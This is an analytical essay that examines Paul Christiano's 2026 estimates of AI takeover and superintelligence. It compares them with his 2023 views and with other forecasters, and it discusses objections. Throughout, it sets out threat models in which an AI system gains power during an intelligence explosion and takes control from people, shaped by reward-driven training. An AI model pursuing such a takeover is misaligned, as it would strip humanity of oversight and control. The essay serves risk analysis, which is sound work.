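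The claim is less likely to be true of older listeners. An 85-year-old has fewer years in which AI could become the cause of death, and a high chance of dying of something else first. A student has a small chance of dying of cancer or heart disease in the next ten years. Nearly all of that risk comes later, and a takeover might happen first. Christiano said "most people in this room", which allows for exceptions such as the oldest. The headline on Gibbs's Newsweek report changed this to "you", which applied the claim to every reader.

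The claim is therefore compatible with his other figures, but it is stronger than the 10% estimate. He attached no condition to it, such as companies building AI as fast as they can. Taken literally, and assuming that half of people die in a takeover, it implies that he puts the probability of an AI takeover in his listeners' lifetimes at roughly 40% or more, even after allowing for whatever governments and companies do to stop it.

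## How his estimates have changed

Christiano probably raised his one-year estimate between September and November 2026, from 4% to closer to 10%, but both numbers are too rough to show by how much. The change since 2023 is much clearer. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover over any time period at 22%, and thought it unlikely that very powerful AI would arrive by 2030.

### The September numbers

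Christiano gave the September estimates in a footnote to his statement on joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. His all-things-considered estimates were 4% for one year and 15% for three, and he introduced them with "If I had to quantify my uncertainty".

Dellinger reports both figures correctly and notes that they are subjective, but describes the event only as a "catastrophic loss of human control". Christiano wrote "catastrophic and irreversible", so a disaster after which people regained control would not count toward his 4%.

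The footnote is attached to a sentence about the risk that "rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" leads to the loss of control. On a strict reading, the 4% excludes loss of control without such an acceleration.

The two figures imply that the yearly risk rises after the first year. A steady 4% a year would give about 11.5% over three years. To reach 15%, the risk has to average about 5.9% a year in the second and third years, since 0.96 × 0.941 × 0.941 is about 0.85. Eleven of the 15 percentage points come after the first year, which fits his later remark in Toronto that much of the risk was further in the future.

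A rising risk makes sense if AI keeps improving, which Christiano expects. Scott (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reports that Christiano, in his second Toronto lecture, saw "really no evidence" that progress would slow in the next four years. He thought another ten years of progress was reasonably likely. He was talking about progress slowing by itself, so the headline doesn't mean he has given up on people choosing to slow it down.

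### Was November an increase?

Taken at face value, the change from 4% to 10% raises the odds of a takeover from 1:24 to 1:9, a factor of about 2.7. To justify it, Christiano would need evidence about 2.7 times as likely to appear if a takeover is coming within the year as if it isn't. That is a moderate amount of evidence, and it could accumulate over two eventful months.

Such a jump is not a sign of bad forecasting either. Suppose a good forecaster gives 100 events a 4% chance each, so about four of them should happen. If 40 of the estimates later rise to 10%, about four of those 40 events should happen, leaving none expected among the other 60. So up to 40% of a good forecaster's 4% estimates can rise to 10%.

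However, Christiano's November wording, "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", makes the comparison difficult. Someone who still believed the September figure of 4% could have said the same thing, because 4% is proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%. It is four times as large as 1%, while 10% is two and a half times as large as 4%.

Christiano seems to have meant 10% as a rough estimate of the risk, not just as the nearer of two round numbers. Patel had asked where he would place the risk, and Christiano could have repeated his published figure of 4%. He then said that the risk would be significantly more than 10% at full speed.

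In 2023 Christiano warned that he gave different numbers on different days, sometimes because of new evidence but usually because the numbers were imprecise. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The odds at 66% are about four times the odds at 33%, a wider spread than between 4% and 10%. He was warning about some guesses he had made in passing, and he presumably took more care over a public statement about joining OpenAI's board. But the warning is still a good reason not to infer much from two numbers given ten weeks apart.

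He was also imprecise about timing in Toronto. On the Monday he warned of a meaningful risk within six to 12 months, but on the Tuesday, according to Scott, he spoke of "material risk even within the next six to 18 months".

The later start date explains almost none of the increase. The year he discussed on the podcast ends about ten weeks after the year in the September footnote, so it replaces ten weeks at the lower first-year rate with ten weeks at the higher second-year rate. On his September figures, that would raise the estimate from 4% to about 4.4%.

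The difference in definition could make the increase look too large or too small. If the September event required a rapid acceleration, the November event is broader, and some of the increase comes from counting more scenarios. But people can lose control of AI systems months before the systems take over, so September's one-year estimate for loss of control could include cases that November's one-year estimate for takeover leaves out. In that case, the real increase is larger than it looks.

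The best evidence that Christiano changed his mind is that the news he cited came after the September statement. The burst of mathematical results came in October, and METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. Constantin presents the two together as what changed his view. Christiano told Patel that the prospect of very powerful AI had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks".

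In Toronto, Christiano argued that October's advances in mathematics had surpassed those of the previous decade. He said that for many people this was "an extremely alarming warning shot", and asked what would happen if machine learning advanced in the same way. In September he had called the evidence for an intelligence explosion "very uncertain", so two strong results on the speed of AI research ought to have changed his estimates.

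His remark to Patel that the danger was no longer hypothetical is weaker evidence of a change since September, because he didn't say when the shift began. He had already written in the September statement that he "now" believed there was a meaningful risk in the very near term, so at least part of the shift had happened by then.

Christiano's two three-year estimates are not directly comparable, because the 15% allowed for whatever people might do to reduce the risk, while the coin flip applied only to the fastest path. Dellinger puts the coin flip just before the September estimates, so a reader could easily conclude that the three-year risk had risen from 15% to 50%. If the all-things-considered odds rose by the same factor of 2.7 as the one-year odds, 15% would become 32%. Christiano would presumably call that high, and it is below the 50% he hoped was too pessimistic.

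### What he believed in 2023

In an April 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast, Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die, and "maybe" close to a 50-50 chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Bove (2023) reported these estimates in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*.

That year he also published a longer list of probabilities, because people had misinterpreted some numbers he had given on a podcast. In the list, "powerful AI" means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

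| Event | Christiano's estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI that people build takes over | 15% |
| That AI does not take over, but it builds smarter AI and a takeover follows later | 7% |
| Any AI takeover, the sum of the first two | 22% |
| Most people die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI, from a takeover or anything else | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

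The estimates overlap, so the whole column can't be added up. A takeover accounts for at most 22 of the 46 percentage points in the last row. The rest covers outcomes in which humanity ruins its future without an AI takeover.

Christiano's estimates of 50-50 in 2023 and "something like a coin flip" in 2026 are for different events, so their similarity doesn't mean his view stayed the same. The 2023 estimate was for doom of any kind after human-level AI, whenever that arrived, and more than half of that probability came from outcomes other than a takeover. The 2026 estimate was only for a takeover by November 2029, on the fastest path.

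He told readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". Only the 15% was really related to his day job, and he advised against deferring even to that.

The list also helps estimate the share of people a takeover would kill, which he did not give in Toronto. In 2023 he thought most people would die in about half of takeovers (11% out of 22%). He added that his probability of most people dying was fairly close to the share of people he expected to die. The assumption used above to test his claim about AI accidents, that a takeover kills half of humanity, is therefore close to his 2023 view.

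### The same gap, on a shorter clock

Readers of the 2023 list asked how much of the risk depended on people trying to prevent it. Christiano answered that AI built by people would have about a 50% chance of taking over if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15% with the efforts he expected. If people continued to make no effort indefinitely, he thought an eventual takeover was perhaps 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first.

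Christiano was not sure that a world with "no effort" was possible. Companies want their products to do what customers ask, and he thought this motive, along with modest concern from staff and managers, might prevent a takeover without any new policy. One reader put the risk at 95% or more if society's response was ineffective. Christiano replied that he had "very little idea about how real a problem takeover will be", and that the arguments hadn't persuaded him that takeover was a very strong default.

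The numbers he gave in autumn 2026 are remarkably similar:

| | Little or no restraint | All things considered | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 15%, or 22% with takeovers by AI's successors | No deadline, but nearly all within ten years of powerful AI |
| Autumn 2026 | "Something like a coin flip" | 15% in September, "high" in November | Three years |

In both years he thought that people's actions could determine whether the risk was about 50% or much lower. By 2026 he was applying those odds to the next three years, whereas he had previously applied them to a period that might not begin for decades.

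The match is partly luck. A company building AI as fast and as easily as possible would still fix faults that annoyed its customers, which is not quite the same as making no effort to avoid a takeover. The September estimate also came before the news of October and November. If his overall three-year risk has since risen to about 32%, the gap between his no-effort and overall estimates has narrowed. In 2023, the odds he gave for takeover with no effort were nearly six times his overall odds, but the odds at 50% are only about twice those at 32%. He would then have less faith that realistic efforts will work, or that anyone will make them in time.

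It is also unclear which 2023 figure to use for comparison. His 2023 list separated takeover by AI that people build from takeover by smarter AI that those systems might build later. In an intelligence explosion, the smarter AI follows within months, possibly inside the same company, so the combined figure of 22% may be the fairer comparison.

### From decades to months

The biggest change is in when he expects very powerful AI. In the show notes to a 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel gave Christiano's timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, and called them "relatively modest". Christiano now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a single year if nobody slows down, more than double the 15% he had given for the whole period up to 2030. The comparison is approximate because the show notes don't define the event those earlier figures refer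 to.

In 2023, Christiano gave a 15% chance of powerful AI by 2030 and a 22% chance of takeover once it exists. Multiplying these gives a takeover risk of roughly 3% by 2030, or about 7% if AI that arrived early were twice as dangerous because people had less time to prepare. In September 2026, he put the risk of takeover by September 2029 at 15%.

An earlier date could explain that rise even if he thought AI no more dangerous than before, but his estimate of the total risk seems to have risen too. For an AI accident to be the most likely cause of death for his Toronto audience, it would have to kill more than 21% of them on the Canadian figures, or 13% on the most generous assumption tried above. In 2023 he gave only an 11% chance that most people would die because of a takeover, which is too low to support what he said in Toronto.

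He also describes the danger differently. Bove quotes him as saying in 2023 that the most likely way for people to die involved society first having "deployed a lot of AI everywhere", rather than AI that "comes out of the blue and kills everyone". The scenario he gave Patel in November 2026 begins inside one company during an intelligence explosion, while much of the outside world may still be using older systems. A takeover of that kind could happen before governments and businesses hand over their work to AI.

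Mowshowitz sees more continuity, writing that apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is remarkably close to one he might have outlined in 2016. That seems right about the underlying worry, that people build systems they can't control and competition makes it hard to stop. But Christiano's view of the speed has changed. In the 2023 interview, Patel cited the researcher Carl Shulman's picture of an intelligence explosion, with a thousand years of intellectual or social progress in a month or so. Christiano said his own view was perhaps less extreme, and described AI development as a very fast process "happening over years". By September 2026 he thought six months might be enough for most of a decade's algorithmic progress.

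### How good is his record?

Mowshowitz quotes Christiano telling Patel that he was "generally very happy with many of" his past predictions about AI. Mowshowitz himself judges the field more harshly, writing that progress exceeded the expectations even of people who, like him, had expected it to be fast.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found the same thing. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd’s own forecasts from March 2025, which critics called hype at the time, were also too low.

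Christiano's 2023 timelines look like the same mistake, though nobody can score them yet because 2030 hasn't arrived, and a 15% estimate isn't wrong just because the event happens. If he now sees a one-in-three chance in the first year alone, his estimate for 2030 is probably well above 50%, even allowing for a slowdown. By the same counting argument as before, a good forecaster's 15% estimates should rise to 50% no more than three times in ten. Either the past three years were unusually surprising or his 2023 dates were too late, and Todd's results make the second explanation more likely.

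None of this tests his estimates of takeover. He could have underestimated how fast AI would improve and still be too pessimistic about whether people will control it. Control is a separate question, and in 2023 he admitted to knowing very little about it. The attack on Hugging Face has since added some evidence, but a contained attack can't settle whether 4% or 10% was the better estimate for the year ahead. A forecaster who keeps being surprised by fast progress may also overcorrect and predict dates that are too early.

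## Other forecasters and the main objections

The forecast most directly comparable to Christiano's one-in-three estimate for superintelligence is slightly higher. Few others are as comparable, because most people who gave numbers in 2026 were estimating something else, such as human extinction, mass death or when a certain kind of AI will arrive.

The close match comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and, in one ending, kills almost everyone. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the authors think this will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The second is AI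 that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also brought forward its date for superhuman AI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave an estimate in September, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Hubinger added that Anthropic was "trying its best". Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave another estimate in October in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). The safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic gave a third in late November in an article on X, which Deccan Chronicle covered in *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030,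 Researcher Warns* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, collects much lower estimates. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In September the institute also launched AIRO, which takes the median forecast of four leading AI models (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

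| Forecaster | Event | Time limit | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | November 2027 | None stated | About 10% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence exists | November 2027 | Development does not slow | About one-third |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | End of 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% |
| Lifland | Humanity no longer controls its future | 3–12 months | None reported | "very worried" |
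| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | Gives a date instead | None reported | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | None reported | More than 10% |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None | None stated | About 50% |
| Jurkovic | "Risk to humanity" | 2030 | None reported | 50% |
| LEAP, median expert | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2030 | None | 0.3% |
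| LEAP, median expert | The same | 2030 | Rapid AI progress | 1% |
| AIRO, four AI models | The same | September 2027 | None | 0.01% |

### Which numbers can stand side by side

The AI Futures Project's second milestone is close to what Christiano means by superintelligence, and both forecasts assume that nobody slows down. Their deadlines are about six weeks apart. If the chance of superintelligence stays at one-third a year, Christiano's estimate would be about 37% by the end of 2027, near the bottom of the project's range.

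Sentinel's date is also consistent with Christiano's estimate. At a one-third chance per year, the cumulative probability of superintelligence passes 50% in the summer of 2028. This comparison assumes that Sentinel gives superhuman AI a 50% chance of arriving by its date, and that it means by "superhuman AI" roughly what Christiano means by "superintelligence".

Lifland is worried about nearly the same event that Christiano gives a 10% chance, but doesn't attach a probability to that worry. "Very worried" could describe a 5% or a 50% chance of losing control of the future.

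Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers ten years and counts only outcomes in which everyone dies, so it isn't directly comparable to Christiano's 10%. If half of takeovers kill most people, a steady takeover risk of 10% a year already gives about a 14% chance that most people die within three years. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is only a minimum, so he could agree with Christiano entirely or think the yearly risk is much lower.

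Irving is the more pessimistic of the two about the outcome. If only half of AI takeovers would kill everyone, his 50% estimate would require a takeover to be certain. He gives no deadline for the deaths, and the "two to 10 years" in his essay is the period in which he thinks people's actions will determine the outcome.

Jurkovic's 50% by 2030 resembles the coin flip, but "risk to humanity" is vague. The warning in the article on X covered threats to survival, infrastructure and livelihoods, which are very different events.

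Two surveys are also hard to compare with Christiano's estimates. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on officials' fears that humans will lose control of AI, but a count of "dozens" doesn't tell us how common the view is. In a September poll by Blue Rose Research, 64% of respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, but that figure is a share of respondents, not a probability of disaster.

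The institute's figures are too low for the difference between the forecast events to explain the gap. The four AI models made their forecasts on 10 September, the day after Christiano published his 4%. If half of takeovers kill most people, his 4% implies about a 2% chance of such a takeover, which is 200 times the models' 0.01%. Some of those deaths might come after the year ended, but even if nine-tenths did, the gap would still be 20-fold.

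### How much the agreement counts

People who agree with Christiano often draw on the same evidence he does. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest influence on the AI Futures Project's new dates, and Christiano also cites it. Mowshowitz presents both forecasts as reactions to that assessment. If METR overestimated how much AI is speeding up research, all these forecasts are probably too high.

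These forecasters also influence each other. Häggström already expected faster change when he heard Christiano's podcast interview, which he wrote "adds further fuel to this process". Treating his view as separate support for Christiano's would count some of the same evidence twice.

The field is also small. METR began as a team inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Irving and Christiano worked together at OpenAI. People who have argued with each other for years may agree because they are right or because they share a mistake that an outsider would notice.

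A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* equally good forecasters make errors with a correlation of *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent forecasters:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.8, five forecasters provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, so the other four add very little to the first. At a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 1.7. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI safety researchers, but it is surely well above zero.

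The same caution applies to the low estimates. LEAP's experts read many of the same papers, and AIRO's models learned from text that included published forecasts like these.

### Estimates without a model

Christiano didn't derive his numbers from an explicit model, so a critic who thinks the one-year risk is 2% can't check them step by step to find an error.

The AI Futures Project does have a model, but it did not predict the autumn's faster progress. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely moved and that better modelling had made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they concluded from METR's figures that AI had progressed at 1.7 times the historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

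They then tried several ways of predicting the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Keep only runs of the model that match the speed-up in METR's report | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's effect on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
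| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The results are more than a year apart, and choosing between them requires the same kind of judgment that Christiano uses. The authors warned that their work might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Even when a model fails, its makers can look for the assumption that went wrong. Lifland and colleagues published a list of candidates within a week of METR's report. If Christiano's 10% turns out to be a bad estimate, it will be much harder to learn why.

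All these methods predict when AI will reach some level of ability, but not whether such AI would take over, which is the more uncertain part of his 10%. The objection is therefore fairly weak against the one-third estimate, where simple projections give similar answers, and much stronger against the takeover estimate.

### Can anyone score a takeover forecast?

Forecasters usually earn trust by making many predictions and seeing how often they come true. An AI takeover can happen only once, and people might not be able to check the forecasts afterwards.

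A year without a takeover is weak evidence about which forecaster was right. Someone who gives a 10% chance of takeover in a given year assigns 90% to no takeover, and someone who gives 1% assigns 99%, so a year without one is only 1.1 times as likely under the second estimate. If both repeated their estimates every year, it would take about 24 such years in a row to favour the 1% forecaster by ten to one.

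The superintelligence estimate is easier to test. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance at 3% if development doesn't slow. If superintelligence arrives, Christiano will have given that outcome 11 times as much probability as the sceptic did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given that outcome only about 1.5 times as much probability as Christiano did. One year could therefore produce strong evidence for Christiano but only weak evidence against him. If developers slow down, it would produce no evidence either way.

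The objection that nobody can score Christiano's 10% estimate applies equally to an estimate of 0.01%. Governments and companies still have to decide how fast to build AI, and whatever they decide will imply some probability. Forecasters can test people on related questions that resolve sooner, as the Forecasting Research Institute has done.

### What the tournaments found

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters. Participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The two groups' final forecasts differed widely on the largest risks.

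By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the results for three tests of language models show by how much:

| Test | Probability experts gave the actual result | Probability superforecasters gave it |
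|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts gave each of the three results two to three and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Together, the results probably favour the experts by a factor much closer to three than to 17, which is roughly the product of the three ratios. Multiplying the ratios would treat the results as independent, but the rapid improvement of language models explains all three.

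In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The organisers had picked people who strongly disagreed, so the 167-fold gap is wider than it would be between typical experts and typical superforecasters.

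Later panels also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd adds that over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected such a result in about 2054. Todd himself forecast that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. AI had reached 94% by September.

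These misses are a good reason to distrust the panel's dates. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, while Christiano puts the chance of something stronger within a year at one in three.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the expert panel considered a scenario in which AI progressed rapidly and could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Speed therefore explains only part of the disagreement about risk, so doubts about the panel's forecasts of AI speed give less reason to distrust its low estimates of risk.

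So an expert who agreed with Christiano about speed might still put the danger far below his estimate. Dividing his 10% for takeover by his one-third for superintelligence gives about a 30% chance that superintelligence, if it exists, takes over within the year. His actual estimate of that chance is probably higher, because the one-third applies only if nobody slows down. If half of takeovers kill most people, a 30% chance of takeover means a 15% chance of mass death. The experts' figure for 2050, which leaves time for the consequences to unfold, is 5%.

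One reason some panel members gave is that smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

The US government has already acted once, suspending foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models on 12 June, two days after the survey closed. But limiting who can use a finished model doesn't stop a company from using a better one for its own research, which is where Christiano expects the trouble to start. He also doubts that anyone could slow down in time once an intelligence explosion had begun. Panel members who expect a series of warnings assume a slower process than the one he fears.

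The panel answered in May and June, before the Hugging Face attack, the mathematical results and METR's assessment. Its next estimates may be higher.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI is a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies need time to turn it into useful products, and people and institutions take longer still to change how they work. In fields where mistakes can do serious harm, such as medicine, caution slows adoption further. On this view, a clever AI system becomes powerful only if people connect it to things that matter, and they can limit what it is allowed to do.

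The economy has so far behaved much as they would predict. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Forecasters were, however, badly wrong about what AI could do.

Christiano's scenario partly avoids this argument because an intelligence explosion could happen even if only the company that builds the AI adopts it. That company has strong reasons to use its own systems immediately, and it already uses them for much of its research. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not delay the explosion.

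The argument is stronger at the next stage, when the AI would have to beat a government that may not yet depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that defenders can use AI too, and that ordinary security measures, such as giving a system only the access its task requires, work even if nobody has solved alignment. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't refute their argument, because OpenAI had left many protections out of the July tests.

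They disagree with Christiano about whether a system can become so capable that it no longer needs people to give it power. The slow spread of earlier technologies is a poor guide if a few months of research inside a data centre can produce AI that outwits every defender, but 10% within a year is much too high if the physical world and human institutions slow down even very clever systems. Looking at past technologies can't settle this, because none of them could make plans or look for ways around their users' restrictions.

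### Fear of people more than of machines

The journalist Carl Franzen worries more about people using AI to hurt each other than about AI causing human extinction. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), his September response to Coxon and Hubinger, gives two reasons to doubt that extinction will happen. The first is that an AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. The second is that if such an AI did attack, people could fight back with many tools, including equally powerful AI systems that had stayed on their side.

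The first argument depends on intelligence leading to good values. Christiano's account of training gives no reason to expect that, since training strengthens whatever earned reward, and a more intelligent agent may just be better at earning it. Even if Franzen is right, the AI might value people and still take control from them. Nobody would die in that case, but the loss of control would meet Christiano's definition of a takeover.

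Friendly AI systems would be a real help if they existed. But if one company's models improve much faster than everyone else's, there may be nothing outside the company that can match them, and copies of the same model could share the same fault.

The psychologist Steven Pinker is also sceptical of AI doom, for a reason that conflicts with Franzen's. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and doesn't bring a desire for power. If so, it doesn't bring a love of humanity either. Christiano can accept Pinker's point, because he thinks the dangerous goals would come from training. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) criticises a different forecaster, the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* who has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, without giving a date.

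Experts on other dangers also rank misuse highly. In October, a scientific commission identified 17 major threats to the world's population before 2100. Of these, it thought only nuclear war and the malicious use of AI could cause extinction, Laranjeira (2026) reports in *A inteligência artificial pode levar à extinção da humanidade até 2100?* ("Could artificial intelligence lead to the extinction of humanity by 2100?").

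Someone could accept a 10% risk of takeover and still think that misuse is twice as likely to kill people. But the two fears can lead to different policies. A person who mainly fears misuse may want to restrict who can use the best models, which wouldn't help against a takeover that began inside the company that makes them.

### A reply from someone who mostly agrees

In a reply that names Christiano, Mowshowitz largely shares his concerns, with some reservations. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, a more cautious estimate than the AI Futures Project's. He calls losing control of the future that year "a realistic possibility, although unlikely". Christiano, whose estimate for a similar period is 10%, would presumably agree.

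Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He wants plans that would work if it arrives then and plans that would work if it doesn't.

He is also impatient with everyone who changed their mind in November. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months, and he asks why anyone needed METR staff to confirm it. If he is right, the METR report contained less new information than the sudden change in forecasts suggests, and some of the rise in Christiano's own estimate since September may have been overdue. That would be a reason to expect smaller jumps from similar news in the future, though it would not make the new estimate wrong.

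### Money and the board seat

Dellinger points out that some of the researchers giving warnings work for nonprofits that need donations, which urgency helps bring in. He adds that focusing only on this would perhaps be too cynical. The point applies to Christiano, who runs such a nonprofit.

A financial interest is a reason to check someone's evidence, but it is weak evidence of how large their error is, or even of its direction. The leaders of AI companies have the strongest commercial reasons to exaggerate AI progress. In Todd's comparison, they overestimated it only slightly, while superforecasters, who had far less at stake, underestimated it by more.

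The other objection is that someone who believes AI may soon take over shouldn't sit on the board that controls OpenAI. Christiano joined to help oversee the company's safety practices, and said publicly at the time that it was not doing enough to reduce catastrophic risks. Joining is consistent with his forecast. By his own estimates, his presence would be very valuable if it lowered the one-year risk from 10% to 9.9%, but joining would be a mistake if his reputation made it easier for OpenAI to continue as before. People can reasonably disagree about which is more likely, but that affects only whether he should have joined, not whether 10% is too high.
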